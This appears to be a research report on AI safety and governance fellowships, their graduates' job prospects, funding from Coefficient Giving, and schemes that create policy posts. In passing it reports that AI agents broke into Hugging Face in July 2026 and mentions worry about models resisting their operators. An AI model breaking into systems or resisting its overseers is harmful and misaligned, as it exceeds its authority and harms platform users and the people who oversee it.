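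The order in which people do the programmes gives some support to the training explanation. ERA fellows were about twice as likely to do another fellowship afterwards as to have done one before, while the reverse was true of MATS fellows. Clay also counted 13 direct moves between ERA and GovAI. One applicant had the impression that MATS and GovAI expected more knowledge than ERA, Pivotal or Talos. People who took whatever was available would be unlikely to move in one direction so often. But the pattern would also fit people waiting for jobs, since an ERA graduate who failed to get a job and then won a place at GovAI would look the same in the data as one who had planned to do both from the start.

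Both reasons can apply to the same person. To separate them, a programme would have to ask returning applicants whether they had applied for jobs since their last fellowship and what had happened. About one in eight people in Clay's data had already done a fellowship before the one he was tracking, so repeat fellows take up a noticeable number of places that newcomers might have had.

### Extensions, grants and doctorates

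Many graduates stay on in the programme they have finished. Pivotal offers up to six months of further funding, mentorship and workspace, so a nine-week fellowship can become eight months. It accepted about 90% of applications in its last cohort. In 2024 MATS accepted 36 of 50 applicants for a four-month extension. They needed their mentor's support and had to find their own funding, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Nearly all of them wanted to continue their research, and many considered the extension the only part of MATS in which they produced work they could show others, so for most it was probably more than a stopgap before a job.

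Independent research on a short grant is another common outcome, at least for technical graduates. In the 2024 alumni survey, 29% of respondents were doing alignment research independently, more than a third of MATS's 78%. Only 49% were working or interning for someone else on alignment or on controlling AI systems. Some people prefer to work alone, and MATS has reason to include them because they are doing the work it trained them for. But a grant that ends in six months is a weaker result than a permanent job, and most people who were considering independent research at the end of the extension worried about its stability. One alumnus described it as "incredibly grueling and lonesome". Governance graduates may find independent work even harder, since useful policy work is difficult without access to officials.

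Some graduates start organisations. MATS reports that about 10% of its alumni have co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research. Pivotal names three organisations that its alumni founded, and one IAPS alumna co-founded a research centre and then began a doctorate at Oxford. It is unclear how many of these founders would have preferred a job. Organisations that grow create jobs for later graduates, so 10% of alumni founding organisations may do more to ease the shortage of roles than another 10% finding work.

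A large share of the rest go into graduate study. GovAI lists it first among the alternatives to a governance role, and 4 of the 18 people in MATS's follow-up survey were doing a doctorate, which had been the first choice for at least two of them. Doctoral students don't appear in counts of people looking for work, but three or four years later they often apply for more senior posts. This could ease or worsen the mismatch, depending on what employers need by then.

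### Jobs outside AI safety

A small minority of graduates work on AI capabilities, which means making AI models more powerful. Clay estimated that about 30 people in his data (4.5%) were at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. In the 2024 MATS survey, one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) chose "working/interning on AI capabilities". MATS first listed five former participants in this group and later corrected the number to three, two of whom had replied too late to be in the statistics.

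Someone at MATS has also said that eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. If 80% are in safety, 10% would be in capabilities, several times the share in the survey. The two figures may cover different years, but people who left to build more powerful models also have less reason to answer a safety programme's questionnaire. The difference matters to funders, some of whom consider capabilities work a worse outcome than leaving AI altogether. One reader asked Clay for a breakdown by company for that reason.

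Ordinary policy work and corporate compliance are probably common destinations for governance graduates, but the published data hardly cover them. GovAI counts these jobs under other fields unless the work is on AI governance, while Clay had to decide case by case. A graduate in corporate compliance may have "AI governance" in their job title, and someone skimming LinkedIn could easily have counted them as a success. They could also have missed an official who works on AI governance but whose job title doesn't mention AI.

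### Graduates with no paid work

MATS's follow-up survey of its 2024 extension is unusual because it asked directly about unemployment and MATS published the answer. Five months after the extension, 6 of the 18 respondents were doing independent research, 4 were doing doctorates and 3 had no paid position. MATS called this a "partial failure" of how it prepares people to leave, and blamed a lack of backup plans, the difficulty of moving from a supervised programme into industry, and gaps in technical skill or experience.

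Eighteen people are too few to give a reliable rate, because even in a random sample, 3 out of 18 without a job would be compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 41%. Only half of the 36 people in the extension replied. If all the others had jobs, the share without one would be 8%, and if none did, it would be 58%. Mentors and funders had already endorsed these people's research plans, so one might expect them to do better than the average MATS graduate.

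Almost everyone in the survey had hoped to join an existing organisation, but MATS found no clear case of someone who planned to join a leading AI company and did so. One person who had aimed for such a company was unemployed, as was at least one who had wanted to work at a safety organisation. In the 2024 alumni survey, just over half of the 72 respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer, though some of the others may have turned one down or still been waiting for an answer. About 39% of all respondents would have found job recommendations useful.

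Personal accounts of failed searches are anecdotal and rarer than accounts of success. One anonymous MATS alumnus had been applying "for years" for any AI safety position that fitted their constraints, and had begun to doubt whether they would make a difference in the field. The constraints are unspecified and could be anything from a visa to a family that can't move. The alumnus had also tried short-term grants but found them too stressful. Another alumnus found MATS slightly negative overall because it left them feeling that they had no place in the AI safety community, though they wondered whether that was useful to learn.

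In *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, Clay recalls spending six months "floundering" after his first fellowship, reading careers advice and applying unsuccessfully to one programme after another. That fellowship was Non-Trivial, the pre-university programme, so his experience differs from that of a GovAI graduate who can't find a job. A reader suggested that the usual next step would have been an introductory AI safety course, with the competitive paid fellowships as a long shot.

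Governance graduates who write under their own names tend to be positive. Mason-Williams, in *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, calls the Brussels summit a "fast track to impact" and now helps to organise events for Talos alumni. ERA publishes 12 testimonials, all favourable. A graduate who is still looking for work has little reason to publish an account of it, because the field is small and the next employer may well read it.

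## Did trainees follow the jobs or a changed view of the danger?

There seems to be no published survey of why trainees chose AI governance, so their motives have to be inferred, mostly from timing. Advisers and funders have explained their own moves towards the field. They saw more jobs and more willing governments, and they also changed their minds about the danger.

Job-market following means choosing a speciality because it has jobs, funding or prestige. Threat-model updating means choosing it because of a changed view of how AI could cause severe harm. For example, someone who used to worry about a model that resists its operators may come to worry more about a government that uses AI to stay in power permanently. Better technical control of models would not prevent that, so this person has a reason to move into policy.

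Trainees' motives affect how long the queue for jobs becomes. People who came for the jobs will probably leave if they can't get one, so an oversupply would shrink without intervention. People who came because of the danger are more likely to keep applying.

### What each explanation predicts

| | If trainees follow jobs | If trainees follow the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Applications rise after openings, grants and paid fellowships do | Applications rise after alarming events or arguments, even when nobody is hiring |
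| Choice of track | Several tracks at once, or whichever has most places | One track, even at worse odds |
| When jobs disappear | Move to another speciality | Keep the speciality and look for another employer or country |
| Content of projects | Topics that employers advertise and funders pay for | Topics that fit the person's own account of the harm |

These predictions have exceptions. A student who is frightened by AI but unsure of her talents might tick every track on a form. Someone who chose policy because of the danger might conclude after a political defeat that policy work can't succeed, and leave.

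Trainees could also move into governance because they have changed their minds about what can succeed. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Berger (2024), says the funder looks for causes that are important, neglected by others and tractable, meaning that extra work would achieve something. Someone can think AI is as dangerous as before and still move into governance because governments have become more ready to act. But new government jobs are one of the clearest signs of that readiness, so an outsider could easily think this person was following the jobs.

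### Why 2023 can't separate them

The events of 2023 changed people's views and created jobs at about the same time. Many leading AI researchers signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Britain hosted a summit on AI safety, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI. By early 2024 Britain, the United States and Japan had AI safety institutes. An application for a GovAI fellowship that year would have looked much the same whether the applicant was alarmed by the statement or attracted by an institute's job advert.

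Philanthropic money had also helped bring about some of these events, so the funding came before both the alarm and the jobs. The Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, was a Coefficient grantee, and Berger credits other grantees with contributing to the summit and the executive order.

A little evidence predates the jobs. In a May 2023 post, one person in the field complained that there were as few openings in AI strategy and governance as ever. Three organisations had announced no summer research programme for that year, and the writer presumed that the field was missing out on a lot of talent. If that was right, some people wanted to do this work when there was little to apply for, which would suggest that they were responding to a changed view of the danger rather than to jobs. But the writer had no count of applicants, and readers replied with programmes the post had left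 out, including Horizon's and RAND's.

New money from Coefficient probably did not cause the early rise in policy listings after mid-2023. Berger reports that Coefficient spent 2023 hiring grantmakers and did not increase its grants for catastrophic risks much. Governments and companies seem to have mattered more. According to 80,000 Hours, each briefly overtook nonprofits as a source of AI listings in early 2024. The first trainees to follow the jobs would therefore have been following how governments and companies reacted to the same events that alarmed everyone else.

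### Why 80,000 Hours put governance first

80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its list of careers in late August 2024, and technical safety research dropped to second. *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) gives nine reasons, only one of which mentions the number of jobs. The staff had seen "a particularly large increase" in governance roles and added that governments were readier to act than a few years earlier.

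Three of the reasons concern the danger and its remedies. Governance can reduce harms that would remain even if researchers learned to control AI models, such as catastrophic misuse, permanent totalitarian rule or the suffering of digital minds. The staff thought it plausible, though highly uncertain, that such harms make up most of what could go wrong. They also argued that deliberately choosing the pace of development could give technical researchers more time. If those researchers succeeded, rules would still be needed to make companies use their methods consistently.

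The other five reasons concern the state of the work. Experts were increasingly enthusiastic about technical governance, and people with strong technical records were moving into it. Some roles at AI companies had turned out to be influential. AI governance was less developed than technical research, and companies had begun to lobby against safety policy.

Counting reasons is a crude way to weigh them, since the staff did not rank them and people explaining a decision tend to list everything in its favour. Still, 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, so it can't have promoted governance because it had just noticed the danger. It had changed its view of which harms and remedies mattered. Nor was it only following vacancies, since it had recommended governance careers when, by its own account, very few roles dealt with the most important problems.

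Policy listings began to rise about a year before the re-ranking, so the re-ranking can't have started the rise, although 80,000 Hours later described the two as coinciding. The growth in jobs may have influenced the advice at first, as the staff's own reasons for the re-ranking imply.

The advice could have influenced applicants after August 2024. 80,000 Hours sends its newsletter to more than 500,000 subscribers, and GovAI's applications nearly doubled in the following year, though partly because of an extra fellowship round. A reader who changed plans because of the ranking would fit neither explanation well, because they would be following someone else's judgement, which already combines a job count with a view of the danger.

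### How much of the money comes from one funder

Zurek estimated in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that Coefficient supplies "likely way over 50%" of philanthropic money for AI safety. Readers can roughly check this estimate against *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
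| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Others listed | About $29 million | About $50 million |
| Coefficient's share | About 72% | About 56% |

These are best guesses from public information. They count some money twice, for instance when Coefficient gives to BlueDot and BlueDot makes its own grants. Coefficient's 2025 figure leaves out unpublished grants, and Longview's 2026 figure is double what it moved in the first half of the year. If the forecasts hold, Coefficient's share will fall even though its spending more than doubles. The shares leave out funding from governments and AI companies, so a job at the UK's AI Security Institute doesn't depend on Coefficient the way a job at a small think tank may.

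One funder can influence several of the sources that trainees hear from. Coefficient is the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. According to Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, it also supports BlueDot's courses and several fellowships, including MATS and ERA. A student who hears from a career adviser, a course and a fellowship that governance is important might count three independent opinions, even though the organisations share a funder. The organisations may still have reached their views separately. Berger has also written that Coefficient's grantees and staff disagree deeply about how likely catastrophic risks are and what form they would take.

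Coefficient Giving no longer decides alone how to spend all the money it handles. In 2024, about 15% of that money came from donors other than its founders' foundation, Good Ventures. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that this outside money more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million across all its causes.

### Why the money moved

Coefficient's reasons for spending more were only partly about the danger. After a review that began at the end of 2022, it decided to try to roughly double its spending on global catastrophic risks, including pandemics as well as AI. It planned to do this over the next few years, if it could find good enough grants. Berger names the growing prominence of AI as one factor. That prominence had led to laws and institutes, and rapid progress had led him personally to expect more transformative outcomes from AI. Some colleagues had expected such progress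 all along and changed their views less.

Another factor was the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the FTX Future Fund, a large donor in the same areas. Coefficient had expected the fund to give away tens of billions of dollars, so the collapse cut Coefficient's forecast of future spending on these risks by more than half. By default, Coefficient assumes that the value of funding grows with the logarithm of the total. The value of one more dollar is then inversely proportional to the total, so halving the total makes the next dollar twice as valuable.

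A fall in Coefficient's own assets also favoured grants on catastrophic risks, because it forced Coefficient to raise its standard for grants. Many of its global health grants were only slightly above the old standard, while the best grants on catastrophic risks were far above it. A trainee who followed the new money into AI governance was therefore responding partly to a bankruptcy and a fall in technology shares, neither of which made AI more dangerous.

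New graduates who followed the funder also seem to have missed what it wanted. In *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See*, Hazell (2023) described 12 kinds of people he hoped would apply for Coefficient's career-change grants, including a chip engineer, an information security specialist, a lawyer and a Washington policy professional with a record of changing policy. Only one, a strong writer suited to journalism, clearly needed no established career. Juniors drawn by money probably responded to paid fellowships, which were open to them, rather than to this list.

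By March 2025 the funder's enthusiasm for policy had weakened. Berger saw less appetite for AI safety policy in 2024 than in 2023. California's governor had vetoed a safety bill, the US Senate's forums on AI had produced no meaningful law, and an organised lobby had formed against safety regulation. He thought technical research looked more productive because models had become capable enough for researchers to test predictions about dangerous behaviour, and he regretted not expanding technical grants sooner. One of the funder's grantmakers later said those grants rose from about $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025.

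The change allows a partial test, because Coefficient, the largest funder, was moving towards technical work only months after 80,000 Hours had put governance first. If trainees mainly followed Coefficient's money, governance should have lost ground to technical research in 2025. GovAI's applications rose by about 24% per round. That is weak evidence against money as the main motive, because technical programmes may have grown faster and Coefficient kept funding governance. A proper test needs application counts for both kinds of programme in the same years, which few programmes publish.

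It is harder to tell from fellows' projects whether they followed the jobs. Good Ventures is a private foundation, which can't pay for political campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. Zurek notes that whole groups of projects fall outside what Coefficient will fund. Fellowships that mostly produce research papers suit those limits, but they also suit mentors who are researchers and trainees who enjoy research. A cohort full of papers on chip controls would therefore not show whether anyone chose the topic for the money.

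### What is known about motives

MATS comes closest to collecting data on motives. It scored summer 2026 applicants on the alignment of their theory of change, meaning their account of how their work would reduce the danger. MATS found the score an effective screen that took few resources. However, its analysis covers who gets in and how they perform, and doesn't compare the reasons people gave for choosing policy or technical work.

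Applicants' answers would be poor evidence of motive anyway, because selecting for concern about the danger gives everyone a reason to express it. An applicant who mainly wants the stipend has as much reason to write a persuasive theory of change as one who is very worried. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses power before 2100. A junior who knows that the people hiring hold such views has something to gain by agreeing.

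The track choices are ambiguous as well. MATS applicants chose about 1.6 tracks each, which could mean that they would take any place they could get, or that they cared about the danger but didn't know where they would be useful. MATS recommends making the early choice of research stream optional, because matches between applicants and streams tend to form late in the process. If so, the choices people make on the first form probably reflect few settled convictions.

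Programmes tend to cite employer demand when they explain why they offer governance places, as GovAI does for its applied track. Some programmes have governance mentors only in some rounds, so a trainee's speciality can also depend on who was free to supervise that summer, whatever the trainee thought about jobs or danger.

An anonymous survey after selection would be more useful than application forms because fellows would have no reason to impress a selector. It could ask which speciality they would have chosen if governance and technical research had offered the same number of jobs, and whether they would have applied to an unpaid programme. Even then, people don't always know their own motives.

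### The American retreat as a test

In early 2025, the Trump administration began looking for federal posts to cut. At about the same time, OpenAI and Anthropic said their models were approaching the point at which they could help people design biological weapons, as Berger noted that March. Applications for work on US federal policy should have fallen if trainees followed the jobs, and held steady or risen if they responded to the danger.

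The available evidence doesn't show whether trainees followed the jobs or a changed view of the danger. The rise in searches for Washington jobs on the 80,000 Hours board probably came mostly from federal employees who feared for their posts, and few of them would have been trainees. Applications to GovAI rose over the year, but some people may have applied before the cuts began, and GovAI's main programme is in London.

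Total applications could rise sharply even as Washington's share of them fell. Suppose, using invented figures, that applications for Washington places rose from 1,000 to 1,200 between 2024 and 2025, while those for London places rose from 1,000 to 1,600. The total would rise by 40%, but Washington's share would fall from 50% to 43%, as we would expect if trainees followed the jobs. GovAI can't make this comparison from its own records because it ran its first Washington round in October 2025. Horizon might be able to, since it has placed fellows there for longer.

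A fall in Washington applications would also be ambiguous. Because many US policy roles are partisan, someone very worried about AI might reasonably conclude that two years in a state government would achieve more than two years of waiting for a federal post. But 80,000 Hours points out that chances to change policy can open and close quickly, and that people already in government are best placed to use them, so an equally worried person might stay in Washington through a hostile administration.

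A better test may come from July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The attack was alarming, but the first work it created went to established organisations. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in two main groups to analyse it. One was Redwood Research, which had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. If governance applications jump in the rounds that opened after July while junior listings stay flat, a changed view of the danger would be a better explanation than the job market. The test will lose its value if new laws and evaluation contracts create many junior jobs in the meantime.

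### When following the openings is sensible

Following the jobs can be a good way to reduce the danger, because people without a post have little influence on policy, however accurate their view of the risks. 80,000 Hours argues that governments are often held up more by implementation than by a lack of good ideas, and only people who work in government can do much about implementation.

A job opening is also evidence that the work is needed. The employer has decided it is worth a salary, and usually knows more about what is needed than someone who has read about AI for six months. A graduate who prefers a topic nobody is hiring for may have found a neglected problem, or may not know why employers aren't hiring for it.

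However, *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* calls job boards a "coarse, low-bandwidth signal". An advert shows that an employer is hiring, but not how many good people have already applied. A successful candidate adds only the difference between the value of their work and that of the person the employer would otherwise have hired. The 2024 survey of effective altruism leaders implied that this difference is about a third of the post's total value. A candidate with a one-in-ten chance of getting the job would then add, on average, about a thirtieth of that value (0.1 × ⅓). The true figure would be somewhat higher if the runner-up went on to do something else useful, and lower if the leaders overestimated the difference.

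The same essay argues that attempting a career change that will probably fail can be rational for someone who places a high value on having a direct impact themselves. That may be right for each person, but the field would still lose a great deal of time if a thousand people tried for a hundred posts. None of them can see from a job board how many others are trying.

A vacancy is also weaker evidence of need when the employer depends mostly on one funder. If Coefficient pays most of a think tank's budget, five new posts there may reflect one judgement by Coefficient rather than five separate signs of need. A vacancy in a ministry or regulator is more independent evidence, even if philanthropists helped persuade the government to create the post.

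### Does a surplus keep its own funding going?

A large group of trained people may create pressure to keep paying for their speciality. Programmes want to show donors that their alumni found work. Alumni apply for grants, and some later become the mentors and grantmakers who judge new applicants. If the danger changed and other work became more important, many of the people a funder would ask for advice would have a reason to disagree. This is an inference from incentives, and nobody seems to have measured the effect in AI governance.

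In 2024 Coefficient's Berger estimated that the set of grants that met its standard had been growing by about 50% a year, because more people were working on catastrophic risks. Coefficient planned to spend more for as long as it could find such grants, so training more people would tend to raise its spending. This need not be wasteful if the extra projects are as good as the earlier ones. But a growing governance budget could then reflect a growing number of governance graduates, so it would not be independent evidence that the world needs more of them.

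Coefficient has sometimes resisted the pressure. It raised its standard for catastrophic-risk grants after the FTX collapse and kept the higher standard when it decided to expand. Berger accepted that if the number of good grants stopped growing, Coefficient would eventually have to lower the standard or move money elsewhere. Its technical grants grew rapidly in 2025, when governance trainees were plentiful, so the number of trainees did not stop it from changing its emphasis.

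People can also stay in a speciality after the money has gone. One person in the field recalled that many had quit their jobs to start AI safety organisations when FTX money was available. A few months later funding was back at its old level, with many more people competing for it. The same person guessed that perhaps hundreds had made costly career decisions they would not have made without the FTX money.

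Berger's defence is that training has to come before demand. In the interview with Smith, he argued that philanthropy can build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the people who have it. As an example, he believes policymakers would have acted more slowly in 2023 if Coefficient had not spent years building the field. He is judging his own organisation's investment, and his argument depends on trained people still being available when governments start hiring. Berger also told Smith that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. Unless the institutes can offer better pay or conditions, some of the 2025 fellows may be working for AI companies by the time a regulator wants to hire them.

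## What are programmes, employers and funders doing about it?

Most responses to the shortage of entry-level roles sort applicants better or teach them different skills, and neither adds jobs. A few schemes pay for extra posts, but they are small. Horizon and TechCongress, which place people in Washington policy offices, had 50 places between them in 2026, while several hundred people probably finish governance fellowships each year.

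### Better rejection letters

The applicant who drew the readiness grid also collected rejection letters from 26 organisations and used Claude to look for common features. Almost every letter told people to apply again next time. Nearly half recommended BlueDot, many suggested publishing some work, and a few gave no advice. The applicant doubted that recommending BlueDot helps much, since most people who apply to a competitive fellowship have heard of it, and those who have finished its courses can still feel unable to get started in the field.

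Some organisations do more for the applicants they reject. ML4Good, which runs introductory courses, has seven versions of its rejection letter. It invites overqualified people to apply as teachers, puts people who narrowly missed a place on a waiting list, and directs those who chose the wrong stream to a better one. MATS varies its letter by stage, and one person who reached the last stage received long comments on their work test, many of them written by a language model. Horizon invites the strongest people it rejects from its Career Accelerator, a part-time support programme, to an all-expenses-paid workshop in Washington. It also gives them $400 of credit for help with applications and adds them to lists of promising candidates.

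The collector then wrote two templates, one for applicants who narrowly missed out and one for those who need much more training, and uses them for a fellowship in Lisbon. A commenter with experience of large hiring rounds suggested describing what strong and weak applicants did in the same task, which helps everyone and takes little time. Individual comments take longer, and in some countries they can expose an employer to legal claims if they hint at discrimination.

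Nobody seems to have measured whether better rejection letters keep good people in the field, and the evidence that bad ones drive people out is anecdotal. *On Revolutionary Love in AI Safety* describes a student who spent over two hours applying to a university club's introductory course, lost interest after being rejected, and went to work on ordinary machine learning. A programme with thousands of applicants could randomly send each rejected applicant one of two letters and count who applies again. But more repeat applications would not necessarily be a success. In the invented queue of 400 graduates and 150 jobs a year, when fewer people gave up, each job had more candidates but employers hired no more people. Letters that point people towards other work may do more good than those that encourage them to try again.

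### Referrals and shared records

Programmes could also pass good applicants to one another. The collector proposed direct referrals, a common application platform and a shared database of applicants who narrowly missed out, and a database is in development. Some employers already share applicants' details with their permission. One job-seeker who always gives it has been invited to apply for other roles as a result. Another proposal is for programmes to write recommendation letters for strong applicants they reject, so that the next programme can spend less time assessing them.

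Referrals between programmes could increase the number of people trained, because some governance programmes have had empty places while MATS had a waiting list. The collector's main doubts were whether programmes trust each other's judgement, whether busy selectors would make the effort, and whether data protection law allows referrals.

Sharing verdicts can also lead several programmes to miss the same good applicant. Suppose three programmes each have a 30% chance of overlooking a particular good applicant. The chance that all three do so is about 3% (0.3³) if they judge independently, but 30% if the other two simply adopt the first one's verdict. Since selection scores predict fellows' later performance only weakly, a shared list of applicants who narrowly missed a place is safer than a shared list of rejections.

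### Training for work other than research

GovAI and IAPS run applied tracks for people who want to do work other than research. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, partner organisations propose many of the projects. In summer 2026 the partners included the UK's AI Security Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Fellows have organised event series, managed policy engagement projects, designed training for policymakers and written memos on live policy questions. Candidates need no particular background, but GovAI expects the most promising to have relevant professional experience.

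Partner projects address part of the employers' complaint, because fellows get to know an organisation that might hire them and the partner shares the supervision. GovAI doesn't publish the size of the track or a separate job rate for it, so it's unclear whether fellows on the track find jobs more often than researchers. At IAPS, applied fellows also get weekly coaching and, in some cases, extra money to support a career change.

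The Generator Residency is a newer programme that aims to train generalists, such as programme managers and recruiters. It is a joint project of Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and Kairos, which runs SPAR. The first round, from June to August 2026, had 15 to 30 places and paid residents $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. Residents spent the first weeks developing project ideas, then had a budget to carry one out, such as a conference or a recruitment system for several small organisations.

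The residency prepares people for operations work in programme and talent management. Its organisers say these roles depend more on knowing the field than finance, law and human resources do. Those need specialists, who can do the job without knowing much about AI safety. The organisers hoped to place most job-seeking residents in full-time roles within 12 months, so nobody can judge the result before late summer 2027.

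Horizon's Career Accelerator is larger, and participants can do it alongside a job. La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026) describes nine months of remote mentoring, help with applications, introductions to hiring managers and notice of unadvertised jobs. After an optional training period, the programme takes less than two hours a week on average. Participants can also request up to $100,000 for costs such as moving to Washington or living expenses during an unpaid internship.

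Few people get anything near that amount. In a 2026 job advert, *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, the Horizon Institute for Public Service reported more than 60 participants in two pilot rounds and about $400,000 in grants, an average of at most $6,700 each. It planned to expand to 100 to 150 or more people a year and over $1 million in annual grants. The advert does not include how many pilot participants found policy jobs.

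The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, runs the part-time *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*, another option for people who can't leave their jobs. It pays fellows $5,000 to develop a policy idea over five months and take it to decision-makers. The fellowship is good practice for policy work, but it doesn't pay enough to live on.

### Schemes that pay for posts

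A placement scheme pays someone's salary while they work in a host office. The office supervises them and often gives them the government experience that employers told MATS was missing.

Horizon's scheme starts with part-time remote training from January to March. Fellows then choose which offices to approach, and Horizon helps with introductions and interviews. Most receive several offers, according to Binghamton University, and nearly all find a host. For 2027, base salaries are $78,000 for junior fellows, $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for a new senior level. Junior fellows get six months instead of twelve, though fellows at every level may renew. They can work only at think tanks, which rules out the congressional and agency posts that would teach them most about government.

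In 2026 Horizon was placing 35 people, its largest group so far, and said its staff capacity was the biggest obstacle to expansion. It also advertised a job at Horizon itself that asked for only one or two years' experience. Horizon was willing to sponsor a visa for that job, which it can't do for Accelerator participants. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* reports 15 technologists placed in Congress in 2026, working on subjects from AI to energy.

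Outside funding of government staff attracts political criticism. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes a critic who sees a conflict of interest in the AI industry supplying staff who may write AI laws. Horizon replied that it pursues no particular policy goals and doesn't screen fellows for ideology. The newspaper counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay such staff, but the arrangement depends on politicians continuing to accept it.

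Talos faces a European version of this problem. It has relied mostly on Coefficient, and some public bodies hesitate to take staff paid for by a single American donor. Talos therefore asked other donors for €200,000 to fund government placements, at €20,000 for each six-month junior post. Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026) records a $129,000 grant in July 2026, enough for five or six such posts if Talos spent it all on them.

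The €20,000 covers only the extra placement, because other donors have already paid for recruitment, training and staff. For 2026, Talos projected a budget of €2.5 million and training for about 50 people a year, or about €50,000 each. A year earlier, its appeal on Manifund, a site where projects seek donations, gave a budget of about $2.9 million for 35 to 40 new fellows, or $73,000 to $83,000 each.

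American states have started to create posts as well. The California Council on Science and Technology (CCST) places AI advisers and senior fellows in two state bodies to help carry out California's new laws on frontier AI, according to its *Program Associate (AI Science Residency Program)*. These posts do little for juniors. The *Opportunities Board* listing for the Department of Technology placement asked for a mid-career AI expert. CCST's older policy fellowship, which has up to 15 places across all subjects, requires a doctorate. So does the Michigan scheme described in Arizona State University's *Michigan Science, Technology, and Public Policy Fellowship Seeks AI Expert* (2026), which had one AI opening, at the state's environment department.

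A proposal from FAS is aimed more directly at juniors. Each state would place six early-career technologists in its agencies for ten months to work on AI safety and resilience. The state would pay each of them a $65,000 stipend, or $390,000 in total.

New organisations create jobs too, and Constellation's incubator gives founders four months of funding and operational support. But a start-up with two founders can't supervise many juniors, so most of the jobs would come later, if the organisation survives.

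| Scheme | People | Pay | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI applied track | No separate count | £12,000 for three months | Anyone, though experience is usual |
| Generator Residency | 15–30 in 2026 | $6,000 a month plus housing | Generalists, including juniors |
| Horizon Career Accelerator | 100–150 a year planned | Grants on request | All levels, usually with the right to work in the US |
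| Horizon Fellowship | 35 in 2026 | $78,000 to over $190,000 | All levels, but juniors only at think tanks |
| Talos placements | Best of about 50 fellows a year | About €20,000 per six-month post | Talos fellows |
| CCST policy fellowship | Up to 15 | Salary and benefits | People with a doctorate |

### Apply anyway, or stop applying?

Pivotal's organisers encourage people to apply whenever the expected value is positive. Their calculator favoured applying in an invented example of an undergraduate with a 2% chance of a place, but it is less encouraging for someone with a good job. In another invented example, a professional has a 10% chance, values time at £60 an hour, would give up £16,000 in pay to take a £7,500 fellowship, and puts the career benefits at £10,000. A place is worth a net £1,500, so a 10% chance is worth £150. The calculator adds £10 for what the person learns. If applying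 takes three hours, the time costs £180 and the professional loses £20 overall. If it takes two hours, the professional gains £40.

Someone without savings has to think about what happens after the fellowship. If the professional can't return to the old job and spends as long looking for work as the fellowship lasted, they lose another £16,000. A place is then worth minus £14,500, and applying isn't worthwhile however high the chance of admission. The organisers warn that the calculator treats every pound alike, although a pay cut that means saving less is very different from one that means missing the rent. An undergraduate who can return to a degree afterwards has much less to lose.

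Slow selection adds to the difficulty. People who applied to Horizon by the end of August 2026 will hear back by about the end of November and normally start paid work the following summer. They can keep a job during the training, but those who are already unemployed need another income for most of a year.

People without the right to work in the United States have no chance of a place on the IAPS Washington track, but the remote track is open to people in many countries. GovAI sponsors three-month visas for its London fellowship, but the visa ends with the fellowship, and a British employer would then have to sponsor a new one. The fellowship is therefore likely to do much less for the careers of people who need a visa, unless they know of employers who would sponsor them.

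One demotivated applicant raised a different objection. Many people already apply for as many posts as they have energy for, so each application takes the place of another. The applicant argued that these people would do better to choose posts with better odds, where they are also more likely to reach an interview and learn something.

*Stop Applying And Get To Work* gives the opposite advice. Its author prioritised applications for about seven months before giving up on that approach. The essay recommends choosing a risk to reduce, finding out who already works on it, and offering them specific help for free. The idea is that an organisation will prefer to hire someone whose work it has seen. A collaborator on the essay once handed a small organisation over to a competent volunteer, but nobody has counted how many volunteers get paid work this way.

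The author limits the advice to people who expect advanced AI soon, can motivate themselves and have enough money. Commenters were stricter about money. One recommended having savings for at least six months, and preferably a year, beyond what a person plans to use. Others thought people with dependants should earn money first and work on AI safety for a few hours a week. One commenter had seen people pressured to leave their jobs or degrees when doing so would have put whole families in financial difficulty.

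The advice has another weakness for governance. One commenter pointed out that lobbying is hard to begin without a network and credentials, and that doing it badly can cause harm. The author suggested low-risk help, such as correcting mistakes on an organisation's website, which is useful but teaches little about policy. Someone without the right to work can do such tasks from home, but visa rules can restrict even unpaid work for those who travel to help in person. Employers who came to rely on volunteers would also be choosing among people who can afford to work unpaid.

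Employers could make either decision easier by publishing how many people apply and whether they have ever hired someone who didn't meet the listed requirements. The essay criticises adverts that encourage everyone to apply when an inexperienced candidate has less than a 1% chance. It also suggests a first form that takes under 15 minutes and doesn't ask for a CV. A shorter form would probably attract more applicants, but those rejected would have spent less time applying.

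### What funders could pay for

People disagree about what limits entry-level hiring. One commenter on *Stop Applying And Get To Work* argued that there is no gap for training to bridge, because there isn't enough money for jobs. Others replied that money is fairly plentiful and that the limits are mentors and the vetting of candidates. Funders should pay for posts if money is the limit, but if mentoring and vetting are, new posts may stay empty or go badly until there are more people to supervise them.

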